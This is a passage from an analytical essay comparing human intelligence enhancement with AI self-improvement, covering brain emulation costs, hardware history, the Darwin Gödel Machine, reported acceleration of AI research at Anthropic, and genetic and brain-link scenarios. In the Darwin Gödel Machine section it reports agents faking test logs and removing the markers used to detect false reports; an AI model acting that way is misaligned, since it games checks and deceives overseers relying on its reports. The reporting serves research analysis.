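| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% | Tiny areas, in patients |

To map the wiring, scientists cut a dead brain into slices less than a thousandth as thick as a hair, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Scanning a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 microscopes working in parallel. Software has made tracing much cheaper, and the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for the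 total to reach $1 billion.

Scanning is mostly a problem of scale, which money and better machines might solve, but modelling is harder to solve that way. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how the connections change as the animal learns. To learn this, scientists need to record and stimulate neurons in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will probably never be possible to make such recordings from every cell of a human brain, so a model would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure. Nobody can yet do this reliably in any animal.

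Scientists have not fully emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, though neither wiring nor computing power can be the obstacle. They published its wiring in 1986, and any laptop can run a model of its roughly 300 neurons. Yet a researcher on the OpenWorm project told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. More recent models, linked to a simulated body, reproduce some of its basic movements. Fruit fly models correctly predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming, but they are not complete emulations either.

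*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* likewise treats scanning and "functionalization", turning a scan into a working model, as two largely independent problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so progress might speed up if the field grew.

Computing would become the main limit if those problems were solved. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shorter account of Zanichelli and colleagues' findings, estimates that emulating a human brain would require about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Researchers have already run networks nearly as large as a human brain on large clusters, but with simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring. The hardest part for the computer is now storing the model and moving signals between thousands of chips fast enough, rather than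 doing the arithmetic.

LineShine would run one such emulation at about a fifth of normal speed, even if memory and connections posed no problem. All the AI chips in the world could run about 1,500 at normal speed. That would be a smaller research workforce than many universities have, and a far more expensive one. A takeoff driven by emulated researchers would need many more copies, much faster ones, or a simpler model that worked just as well. Late hardware is not why emulation has yet to succeed, though it could delay a takeoff after the first success.

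### What happened after machines passed the threshold?

Supercomputers passed the lower estimates of the brain's computing power between 2002 and 2008, but human-level AI did not follow soon after, as it should have if hardware were the only thing missing. Moravec had offered a possible explanation in 1998. He wrote that supercomputers were already close to matching a brain, but that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to build one artificial person when millions of ordinary people were available. In his view, AI would have to wait until that much computing power was affordable.

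Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. The forecast was accurate, as graphics cards costing less than $2,000 passed his estimate of the power needed in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same year, but the timing was partly luck, because ChatGPT did not run on one cheap card and OpenAI trained its models on thousands of expensive chips.

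His evidence from robotics is a better guide to cause and effect. For about two decades, AI and robotics researchers worked with computers that performed around a million instructions per second, because as prices fell they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1990s, their computers became about 100 times as fast, and robots soon began to drive long distances. The researchers had been trying to build such robots all along, which suggests that a lack of computing power had been holding them back. But their programs were improving too, so faster hardware may not have been the only cause.

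Vinge had also considered how the forecast might fail. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he suggested that the best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that each doubling of power would add the same small amount. One symptom, as in his "Age of Failed Dreams", would be weak demand for faster hardware. Demand has instead grown quickly. According to the Epoch AI figures, the AI computing power that the world adds each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year. Buyers could be wrong, but they clearly believe they can use the extra power. The levelling off that Vinge feared for the early 2000s did not happen either.

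### Hardware or better algorithms?

Researchers can partly separate the effects of better algorithms and better hardware by holding performance fixed. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, training a program to match it took 44 times less computation. They estimated that falling hardware prices would have cut the cost about 11-fold over the same period. Together, the two made the same result about 480 times cheaper, with algorithms contributing about 60% of the gain when measured in doublings.

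This calculation doesn't show how much the better algorithms depended on faster computers. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many versions, and faster computers let them try more. With the chips of 2012, they might have found only some of the improvements behind the 44-fold gain. Some methods are also useful only in large models, so researchers with small computers would have had no reason to keep them. Nobody has run a proper test, which would give one group of researchers old computers and another new ones, keep each group from seeing the other's results, and compare their discoveries after several years.

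Better algorithms also lower the hardware threshold. If someone found a way to train a model like GPT-4 with 1,000 times less computation, BlueGene/L could have done it in less than five years instead of 4,600. The 2005 machine may therefore have been powerful enough for a program that nobody knew how to write. Hardware more powerful than a brain may not have been a fixed requirement for running such a program, though it is fair to say that researchers needed it to find the program.

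The order in which hardware and software arrive also affects how sudden a takeoff might be. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* describes a possible "overhang", in which programmers discover the missing idea only after hardware has become cheap and plentiful. They could then run huge numbers of copies of the resulting program at once. Something like this already happens on a small scale after each training run. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, a cluster that can train GPT-4 in three months matches about 2,500 brains, and its owner can use it to run copies of the model the day after training ends.

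A larger overhang would require a large stock of hardware that AI developers aren't yet using, but they have been putting new chips to work almost as fast as manufacturers can make them. Spare hardware would help emulated people just as it would help AI systems, but it couldn't make copies of a person enhanced by a drug, an implant or embryo selection.

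## What does AI's own self-improvement show about the human case?

An AI system is far easier to change than a person. Its developers can edit any part of it, make exact copies, and test a new version in hours to months. AI is therefore a rough check on the explanations for the human case, because each predicts something about a mind with those advantages.

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
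|---|---|---|
| Brains are hard to alter | AI improves much faster than people do | AI improves slowly although developers can change all of it |
| Improvements take years to verify | Gains are fastest where a quick test gives a clear answer | Gains are just as fast where results take years to judge |
| Linked minds gain little from the link | Copies with the same knowledge work together well, but the people who check them hold them up | Human checking causes no delay |
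| Each advance makes the next one harder | AI research needs more and more effort to keep up its pace | The pace rises without extra effort |

The hardware explanation predicts only that AI would lag until computers caught up with the brain, and it did.

### Proof or testing?

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest design for a self-improving program, the Gödel machine. It contains a full description of its own hardware, code and goal. One part does the ordinary work while another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now serves its goal better than continuing to search.

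Before a Gödel machine changes itself, it must prove that the change is beneficial, taking into account all later consequences, including later rewrites. If its assumptions about the world are right, it never accepts a change that helps at first and then leads to a dead end. But it would accept almost no changes. A new way of storing memories, for example, might speed up most tasks, but that depends on which tasks come up, which nobody can prove in advance. Gödel showed that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine might never be able to accept some useful changes. No one has built a practical Gödel machine.

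In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They began with a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Their program then repeated four steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Show it a record of a task it failed and have it propose a change to its own code.
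3. Have it write the change, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks and add it to the archive if it still works, even if its score is lower.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round. A version in which the original agent wrote every change did worse, so the agents' better coding helped them improve further.

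Some false improvements also passed testing. One agent wrote a fake log showing that it had run its tests. When the researchers set the program to reduce such false reports, an agent removed the markers used to detect them. Anyone who selects brain enhancements by an early measure can likewise accept false improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are now out of date, and they were modest even when the paper appeared in May 2025. Anthropic's engineers had already reached 49% on SWE-bench with the same language model and tools they designed by hand. That same month, a newer Anthropic model with simple tools passed 70%, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had not done after 80 rounds of improving its tools. The system had rewritten its tools and working methods but left its language model unchanged, so it was closer to Engelbart's work on people's tools and methods than to a change in the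 brain itself.

Later that year Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be, so they judged each agent by its descendants' results. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, similarly distinguishes a system that keeps producing better agents by a fixed method from one that gets better at producing them. IQ gains in enhanced people are likewise weak evidence that those people will be better at developing further enhancements.

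### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies now run a much larger version of this loop, in which each model helps to build the next. According to Anthropic's filing with American regulators, reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), its Claude model wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The filing also shows that between July and September, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported an eightfold increase, measured against 2021 to 2025.

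Engineers will ask for programs they would never have written by hand, so progress doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code. Knowing who leads the work is more informative, and Anthropic tried to measure this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it was automated.

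Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August it led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. A grader that slightly overrated Claude's role might inflate the 26%, but that would hardly explain such a steep rise.

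### Are the models themselves improving faster?

Automating research matters for an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up gains in ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test of this so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared its rise before and after October 2025.

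| Analysis | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

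In May, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed other possible causes of a recent jump in Anthropic's results. The company might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power that it couldn't keep increasing at the same rate. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Catching up is harder to dismiss, because the figure is lower when METR includes every developer.

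The evidence is also harder to judge from outside Anthropic than from inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company's released models could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that only the unreleased ones point to continuing acceleration. Anthropic also had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In a document it made public in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that document.

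A doubling of pace in about a year is more than some specialists expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. No method of human enhancement has produced anything similar.

### Ten times the work for twice the progress

Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how much more.

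1. AI improves through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If the growth of computing power hasn't changed, algorithms have to account for all the extra progress, so they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Finding algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Research labour must then have risen by a factor of 4 to 9.
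3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, the factor needs to be higher still, perhaps about 10.

Cotra describes a tenfold acceleration, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is much better than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close to hers. She also finds that, if the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

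Her calculation is discouraging for human enhancement, because under the same square-root relationship, a drug that made every AI researcher 2% more productive would speed up the discovery of algorithms by only 1%. Yudkowsky's hypothetical researchers with brains 1,000 times faster would find algorithms about 32 times as fast, not far from his own guess of 50.

### Could automated research outrun its bottlenecks?

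Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all of this research and nobody added computer chips. They expect developers could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then jump. But as in the machine case of the growth model, it would keep speeding up only if λ (the return on extra research labour) exceeded β (how fast ideas get harder to find).

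To test this, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program at a fixed standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort doubled every 30 months, efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of effort, so λ was twice β and automated research would accelerate. If effort instead doubled every ten months, λ was smaller than β and automated research would slow down. From evidence in several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

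Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles. The first is that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour, λ is halved without more chips, and the example with a 30-month doubling falls from well above the threshold to exactly on it. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

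The other obstacle is that each new model can take months to train. Here too, they suggest that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a developer could halve the training time and still have twice as much effective computing power for the new model. If the first run took four months and this were repeated each time, the runs would take four months, two, one and so on, and would all fit into eight months. By Ord's theorem, growth still couldn't become infinite, because setting up each run and checking the result takes some minimum time. But even if no run could be shorter than a week, an AI developer would complete more than a thousand runs in the time a child takes to grow up.

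Anthropic's experience fits this account but doesn't really test it. The company keeps adding chips, and people still lead most of the work.

### Checking, and thinking in sequence

Several papers from 2026 are more doubtful. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that a fixed share of every task consists of decisions that an AI system can't infer from what it already knows, so a person has to make them. If a tenth of the work still needs a person, the whole task can never go more than ten times as fast. Adding more copies of the AI doesn't help, since many research decisions depend on the result of the previous one.

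A larger output also takes longer to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by the middle of 2026. If an engineer spent a tenth of each day on review in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much code in the same way would take four and a half days for every day's output. People can't be reading all of it that carefully, so they have to leave much of the checking to software or accept less checking.

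A given error rate matters more on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so only 0.6% of the time. To keep the chance of a mistake between checks below 20%, someone has to check the work every 22 steps at 99% accuracy and every four steps at 95%.

Liang concludes that better AI lowers the human effort per step, but that doubling the task will still double the effort. His own figures seem to support a more optimistic conclusion. He says that going from 90% reliability to 99% takes roughly as much engineering as going from 99% to 99.9%. But each improvement makes the safe interval between checks about ten times as long, from 2 steps to 22 and then to 223. Equal amounts of engineering would therefore keep cutting the number of checks on a given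 task by a factor of about ten.

It also looks doubtful that humans will keep making a fixed share of the decisions. Liang's paper is from March, and the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Liang acknowledges that AI that learns while it works could break the pattern, and that mathematical proofs and software tests can make checking take almost no effort. But many important questions have no such test. Liu and colleagues note that models that review their own work without outside evidence sometimes make it worse, and that errors can build up from one round to the next.

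### The point at which improvement feeds itself

Fast progress can come from a feedback loop, but it can also come from more money, chips and staff. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a version of Yudkowsky's neutron count:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and integration, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the next gain becomes. If R is above 1, an extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effect fades, although ordinary progress continues. This is the same threshold as in the growth model, where θλ has to be greater than β.

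Suppose that a 1% gain in AI could make research 1.2% more productive, that two-thirds of that benefit survives, and that the next gain is 1% harder. R is then 0.8, and the loop fades. If a company finds a way to preserve the whole benefit, R rises to 1.2 and the loop amplifies itself with the same AI, so the change does not depend on reaching a particular level of intelligence.

More researchers and more chips speed up progress in this model without changing R. METR's doubled pace could therefore come from a loop with R below 1, if AI assistance gave a large one-off boost. A loop with R slightly above 1 might be hard to notice for years. To tell whether R is above or below 1, researchers would need to measure how much each new model adds to the productivity of the people and programs building the next. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration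 over the coming year, which makes a one-off boost less likely but isn't a measurement of R.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can compound. However fast the research goes, each cycle can multiply an extra gain by R at most. With an R of 1.5, the gain takes about 1.7 cycles to double, which is about ten months if a cycle takes six months and 43 years if it takes 25 years, as it would with genetic enhancement. A loop that would look explosive in AI could therefore be almost invisible in people, even if it were equally strong.

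Burtsev expects rising difficulty to end many of these periods of amplification. In one of his examples, difficulty doubles by the time AI is halfway to the limit of the current research approach. If the feedback stays constant, R falls from 2 to 1 by then, and amplification stops until someone finds a new approach.

He also shows that several groups can cross the threshold together when none could alone. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.6 from the other's discoveries, the pair has an R of 1.2. Someone who looks for a takeoff only inside one company, or one enhanced person, could miss a feedback loop that runs through a whole field.

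### Editing, testing and copying

AI's rapid improvement supports the claim that brains are hard to alter, but it suggests a different reason from the one Yudkowsky gave. He blamed the brain's tangled design, but a large language model is tangled too. Nobody writes its billions of connections by hand or knows what most of them do. Developers improve it anyway by training many versions, testing them and keeping the best. So people can improve a mind that is hard to understand. Brains are hard to alter because nobody can cheaply make thousands of altered copies of one and throw away the failures.

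This makes slow verification more important than it seemed from the human evidence alone. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which have quick tests. But progress on such tasks is also easier to measure, so gains elsewhere may look slower partly because there is less evidence of them. Some physical delays can also be shortened, though nobody has found a way to make children mature much faster. 金融界 reports that Anthropic's researchers, with Claude's help, cut the time needed to purify a type of protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes. Kelly, in his argument against "thinkism", assumes that the pace of laboratory work is fixed, but a better method greatly sped up this step.

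AI's self-improvement supports the claim that each advance makes the next one harder, but weakens it as a complete explanation. If Cotra is right, Anthropic needs about ten times the research labour to go twice as fast, and that multiple has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Progress still sped up because AI added research labour faster than ideas became harder to find. The same difficulty would slow human enhancement more, since it has no comparable source of new researchers.

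The results for linked minds are mixed. Human review became a bottleneck, as the explanation predicts, but a partly automated company still roughly doubled its pace. Linking people and machines can therefore bring large gains when one side keeps improving. Copies of one model also start with identical knowledge, which human colleagues need years of shared study to approach.

### Where the comparison fails

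AI differs from people in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from its progress how much each difference matters. A better comparison would use the same AI in two fields, such as software, where tests take minutes, and drug development, where trials take years. If the AI sped up both equally, slow verification would matter less than it appears to.

Another difference is that, until recently, AI was learning to do things people could already do, with a huge written record of how they did them. Someone enhanced beyond every living person would have no such record to learn from, and progress in AI might slow down for the same reason once it moves beyond human examples. Companies have also spent far more on AI than anyone has spent on raising human intelligence.

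Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. Burtsev's answer is the whole system of models, researchers, computers and review procedures. People in that system still choose the goals, supervise the work that Claude leads and do much of the rest. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. The trend could stall, AI could go on to build its own successors, or people could keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic places itself on the third path.

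Anthropic's engineers count as augmented people because they use Claude to build a better version of Claude. This has sped up their work, a result that Engelbart hoped for but his own staff never achieved. But nearly all of the gain stays in Claude. Without it, the engineers would work at about their old speed, while the next version of Claude would keep everything they had built into it.

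## Would a takeoff follow if strong enhancement were common?

Claude speeds up engineers without changing their brains, and methods that do change the brain have produced only small gains so far. To find out what else might prevent a takeoff, we can imagine a world with many genetically enhanced people, one with fast links between brains, and one with emulated people who can be copied. The assumptions below are generous to enhancement.

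### Many genetically enhanced people

Suppose clinics can raise a child's expected IQ by three standard deviations, to 145, and a tenth of parents use them. If these children's scores vary around 145 as much as other people's vary around 100, half of them will score above 145. The share of all babies who grow up to score above 145 will rise about 38-fold, and the share who score above 160 will rise about 500-fold.

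Each turn takes as long as these children take to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post in favour of human enhancement, estimates that such a child would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Even then, if careers run from age 25 to 65, the first enhanced researchers belong to only one of 40 working year groups, and it takes another 40 years for enhanced people to be present in all of them. If they have by then raised total research labour tenfold, discoveries would come about three times as fast under the square-root relationship that Cotra used for AI research. That would transform science, but it would take 65 years from the birth of the first enhanced children.

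People disagree about how soon large genetic gains in intelligence could start. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader guessed that gains of 20 to 30 IQ points were about 50 years away, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone risked a bigger change. A reply suggested that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years, but the children would still have to grow up. The estimates differ partly because the first allows much more time for verification. On either estimate, a takeoff would not happen within a few years.

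The next limit would be knowing what to change. Once millions of people had IQs around 145, geneticists could study them, which would make the next step less speculative. Eventually geneticists would run out of helpful variants. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions engineering larger brains and skulls. No living person could provide data on those changes, so researchers would have to start verification again with new children.

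### Fast links between brains

In the second world, every researcher has a safe implant that reads and writes brain activity in great detail. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* makes the optimistic case that the amount of information an implant can carry is the only fundamental bottleneck. An artificial neural network represents each thing it recognises as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar things get similar lists. The essay's central claim is that brains do much the same, and that a simple formula could convert between them:

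y = Wx

Here x is a list of numbers from one brain, y is the matching list for another, and W is a table of conversion weights. If each list had 1,000 numbers, W would have a million entries. Software might estimate these weights from recordings of both people looking at the same pictures. The essay predicts direct telepathy, shared memories, downloadable skills and eventually "hive-mind" societies of brains and AI. Nobody has shown that such a simple conversion works for abstract thought, but suppose it does.

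Each turn could then be short. Programmers might rewrite the linking software in days, and users might need six months to learn the new version. But suppose researchers spend 60% of their time talking, reading and teaching, and each version of the link halves the time these tasks take. Their output rises to 1.4 times the original level after the first version, 1.8 after the second and 2.1 after the third. It can never exceed 2.5 times, because the rest of their work takes as long as before. The turns are 50 times as fast as in the genetic world, but the gains almost run out within three years.

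Downloaded skills would save researchers years of training, but only once, because researchers who had every known skill would still have to discover new ones. Downloading a skill is also harder than it sounds, because a skill depends on the connections between a person's neurons. The implant would have to either rewrite those connections or keep the skill on a computer that the brain could access, and that computer would be an AI assistant with a very fast interface.

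People who share thoughts also share mistakes, which limits how much accuracy they gain by combining their judgments. If constant linking raised the correlation between people's errors to 0.64, averaging a million judgments could cut the typical error only to 80% of one person's. Averaging the judgments of four unlinked people whose errors had a correlation of 0.25 would cut it to 66%. A million linked people might therefore judge less accurately than four unlinked ones.

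The links could still contribute to a takeoff if AI systems on the network did most of the thinking. In Rebecca Rapple's entry in the Future of Life Institute's contest, described by IEEE Spectrum (2022), an AI called TAI has a direct connection with nearly every person on earth. TAI's developers could improve it far faster than anyone could improve the people connected to it, so a takeoff in that scenario would be mainly an AI takeoff.

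### Emulated people

In the third scenario, whole brain emulation works. Today's AI chips together could run only about 1,500 emulated people at normal speed, and running one of them 1,000 times faster would take two-thirds of the chips. The first emulated researchers would therefore be few or slow.

They could, however, improve the software that runs them. If leaving out unnecessary biological detail cut the computing each person needs from 10¹⁹ operations per second to 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle estimate), the same chips would run about 15 million people. The number of people would have doubled a little over 13 times, and whether a takeoff followed would depend on how long each doubling took.

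- If the first takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, 13 doublings take 4.7 years.
- If each later one takes 20% more time, they take more than 48 years.

The first case is a rapid takeoff in the amount of research labour. The emulated people would have to become cleverer as well as more numerous for there to be a takeoff in intelligence. *Biological superintelligence* suggests giving them extra neurons.

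Testing such changes could be very quick if the altered copies ran much faster than a brain. But most alterations would probably fail, and each failed copy would be a person. Someone would have to decide whether to keep it running, pause it or delete it, and many people would refuse to create it at all. Once the emulated researchers could no longer make their software more efficient, they would need more chips, and construction crews take years to build a chip factory no matter how fast its designers think.

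### Which explanations are left?

| | Genetic enhancement | Linked brains | Emulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | A tenth of babies have an expected IQ of 145, with normal spread; careers last from 25 to 65; research labour eventually rises tenfold; discovery rises with its square root | Every researcher has a safe implant; thoughts convert between brains; communication takes 60% of research time; each version halves what remains | Emulation works; each person needs 10¹⁹ operations per second at first and 10¹⁵ later; the stock of chips is fixed; the first doubling takes a year |
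| **Time per turn** | 25 years, for children to grow up | 6 months, to learn the new link (assumed) | A year at first, to find better software; later turns shorter or longer |
| **Next limit** | Helpful variants, and data on people beyond today's range | The speed of each brain, and shared mistakes | Chips |
| **Rapid takeoff?** | No | Not from the links alone | Yes if doublings speed up by 20% each; no if they slow down by 20% |
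| **Explanations that survive** | Slow verification; harder ideas; little gain from links | Harder ideas; brains hard to alter | Harder ideas; too little hardware |
| **No longer available** | Brains hard to alter; late hardware | Little gain from links; late hardware | Brains hard to alter; slow verification, once chips are plentiful |

Rising difficulty is the only explanation that still applies in all three scenarios, because better brains, links or copies don't make the remaining problems easier. The genetic scenario doesn't need it, since children take too long to grow up for a rapid takeoff, however much each generation gains. In the emulation scenario, a takeoff could take five years or half a century, depending on how much harder the problems get. Linked brains remain hard to alter because an implant adds connections to a brain without redesigning it.

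### Enhanced people might build AI sooner

Genetically enhanced people could work on AI instead of brains, and those who wanted quick results would have good reason to. Enhancement could then start an intelligence explosion in AI rather than in the enhanced people themselves. The years they took to grow up would delay its start but wouldn't limit the speed of later rounds of improvement.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has set out arguments for and against the view that making people more intelligent would be dangerous. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone unless researchers first solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people want. He begins with a "reversal test" in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written under the name tsvibt. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely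 to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help.

Benson-Tilsen argues more specifically that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Operating on a patient requires an understanding of anatomy, for example, while cutting one open requires only a knife. An AI developer who wants to cause some large effect can keep trying, whereas one who wants a safe AGI may get only one attempt and so must rely on theory. Benson-Tilsen also hopes that cleverer researchers would notice the danger sooner, and that millions of geniuses curing diseases would remove the main excuse for taking the risk. The *FAQ* concedes that the last effect is probably small, since many people in AI want money, power or status.

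*HIA and X-risk part 2* considers reasons to think the opposite. It distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas with huge training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Extra intelligence would speed up Blue research more, because Blue research depends more on hard ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since it needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Regulators could fall behind, because persuading voters and negotiating laws takes time and patient explanation, which cleverer people can't speed up as much.

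Even speeding up alignment and AI development equally might not help. If alignment needs 40 years and dangerous AI needs 30, doubling everyone's productivity cuts these to 20 and 15, and the dangerous AI still comes first. Benson-Tilsen also responds to his own reversal test, noting that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could weaken them.

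Much depends on whether enhancement helps alignment more than it helps work on more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment needs a few extremely intelligent people, while building more powerful AI can also use many moderately intelligent ones. On that view, a world with genetic enhancement looks fairly hopeful, because the number of people with IQs above 160 rises much more than the number above 145. But a commenter said that about 11 million people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. Even if 11 million is too high, as others thought, this is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone leads people to work on the problem.

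Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more confident. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call on scientists, investors and policymakers to help create enhanced researchers. They argue that humans come "pre-aligned", with familiar motives and reasoning that others can usually follow, and that people have some chance of telling who is kind. If the enhanced researchers couldn't solve alignment, they might still design better treaties and professional rules.

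This is a good argument for modest enhancement of adults whose characters are already known, but it is weaker for children far outside the normal range. Benson-Tilsen worries that other people would find it harder to persuade such children, support them or notice when they were lying. He also assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, so nobody could reserve it for kind people.

Timing may matter more than any of this. According to the *FAQ*, genetic enhancement would do almost nothing to reduce the danger from AGI if AGI came within 15 years. Its case for starting anyway assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI arriving. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without AGI is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%, and for 50 years it is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. If enhanced people could make the world safe, having them do it in 40 years instead of 50 would improve the odds by about 5 percentage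 points, or by about 1 point if the yearly chance were 10%.

The calculation leaves out any effect enhanced people have on the danger. If they start work in year 25 and raise the yearly chance of the danger from 5% to 8.2%, the chance of reaching year 40 falls to 7.7% and the whole benefit disappears.

### Law, medicine and public unease

People may also hold enhancement back on purpose. Heritable genome editing, which makes changes that a child can pass on, is the clearest case. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2025 three organisations from the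 cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

Medical approval holds back other methods. Regulators weigh the risks of a treatment against the illness it treats, and a healthy person has no illness to justify the risk. A surgeon can more easily defend putting electrodes into the brain of someone who can't speak than into the brain of someone who wants to think faster. Many people also dislike the idea. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 56% of American adults said widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13% said it would be good.

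Restraint does little to explain why enhancement has not led to an intelligence explosion so far. Millions of people have used stimulants and memory training, which still produce small gains, and no one knows how to edit an embryo for a large gain, even where the law might allow it. Restraint has probably slowed research, though. The *FAQ* describes human enhancement as somewhat taboo and short of money and talent.

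Restraint would matter more once a method worked, but it would also be harder to maintain. The *FAQ* points out that the techniques for reducing a child's risk of disease are almost identical to those for raising intelligence, apart from the choice of genes. A clinic allowed to prevent heart disease would need little more than a different list of variants to raise intelligence. Partly for this reason, the *FAQ* predicts that legal obstacles will be manageable as the techniques become safe.

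### Could competing states hold back?

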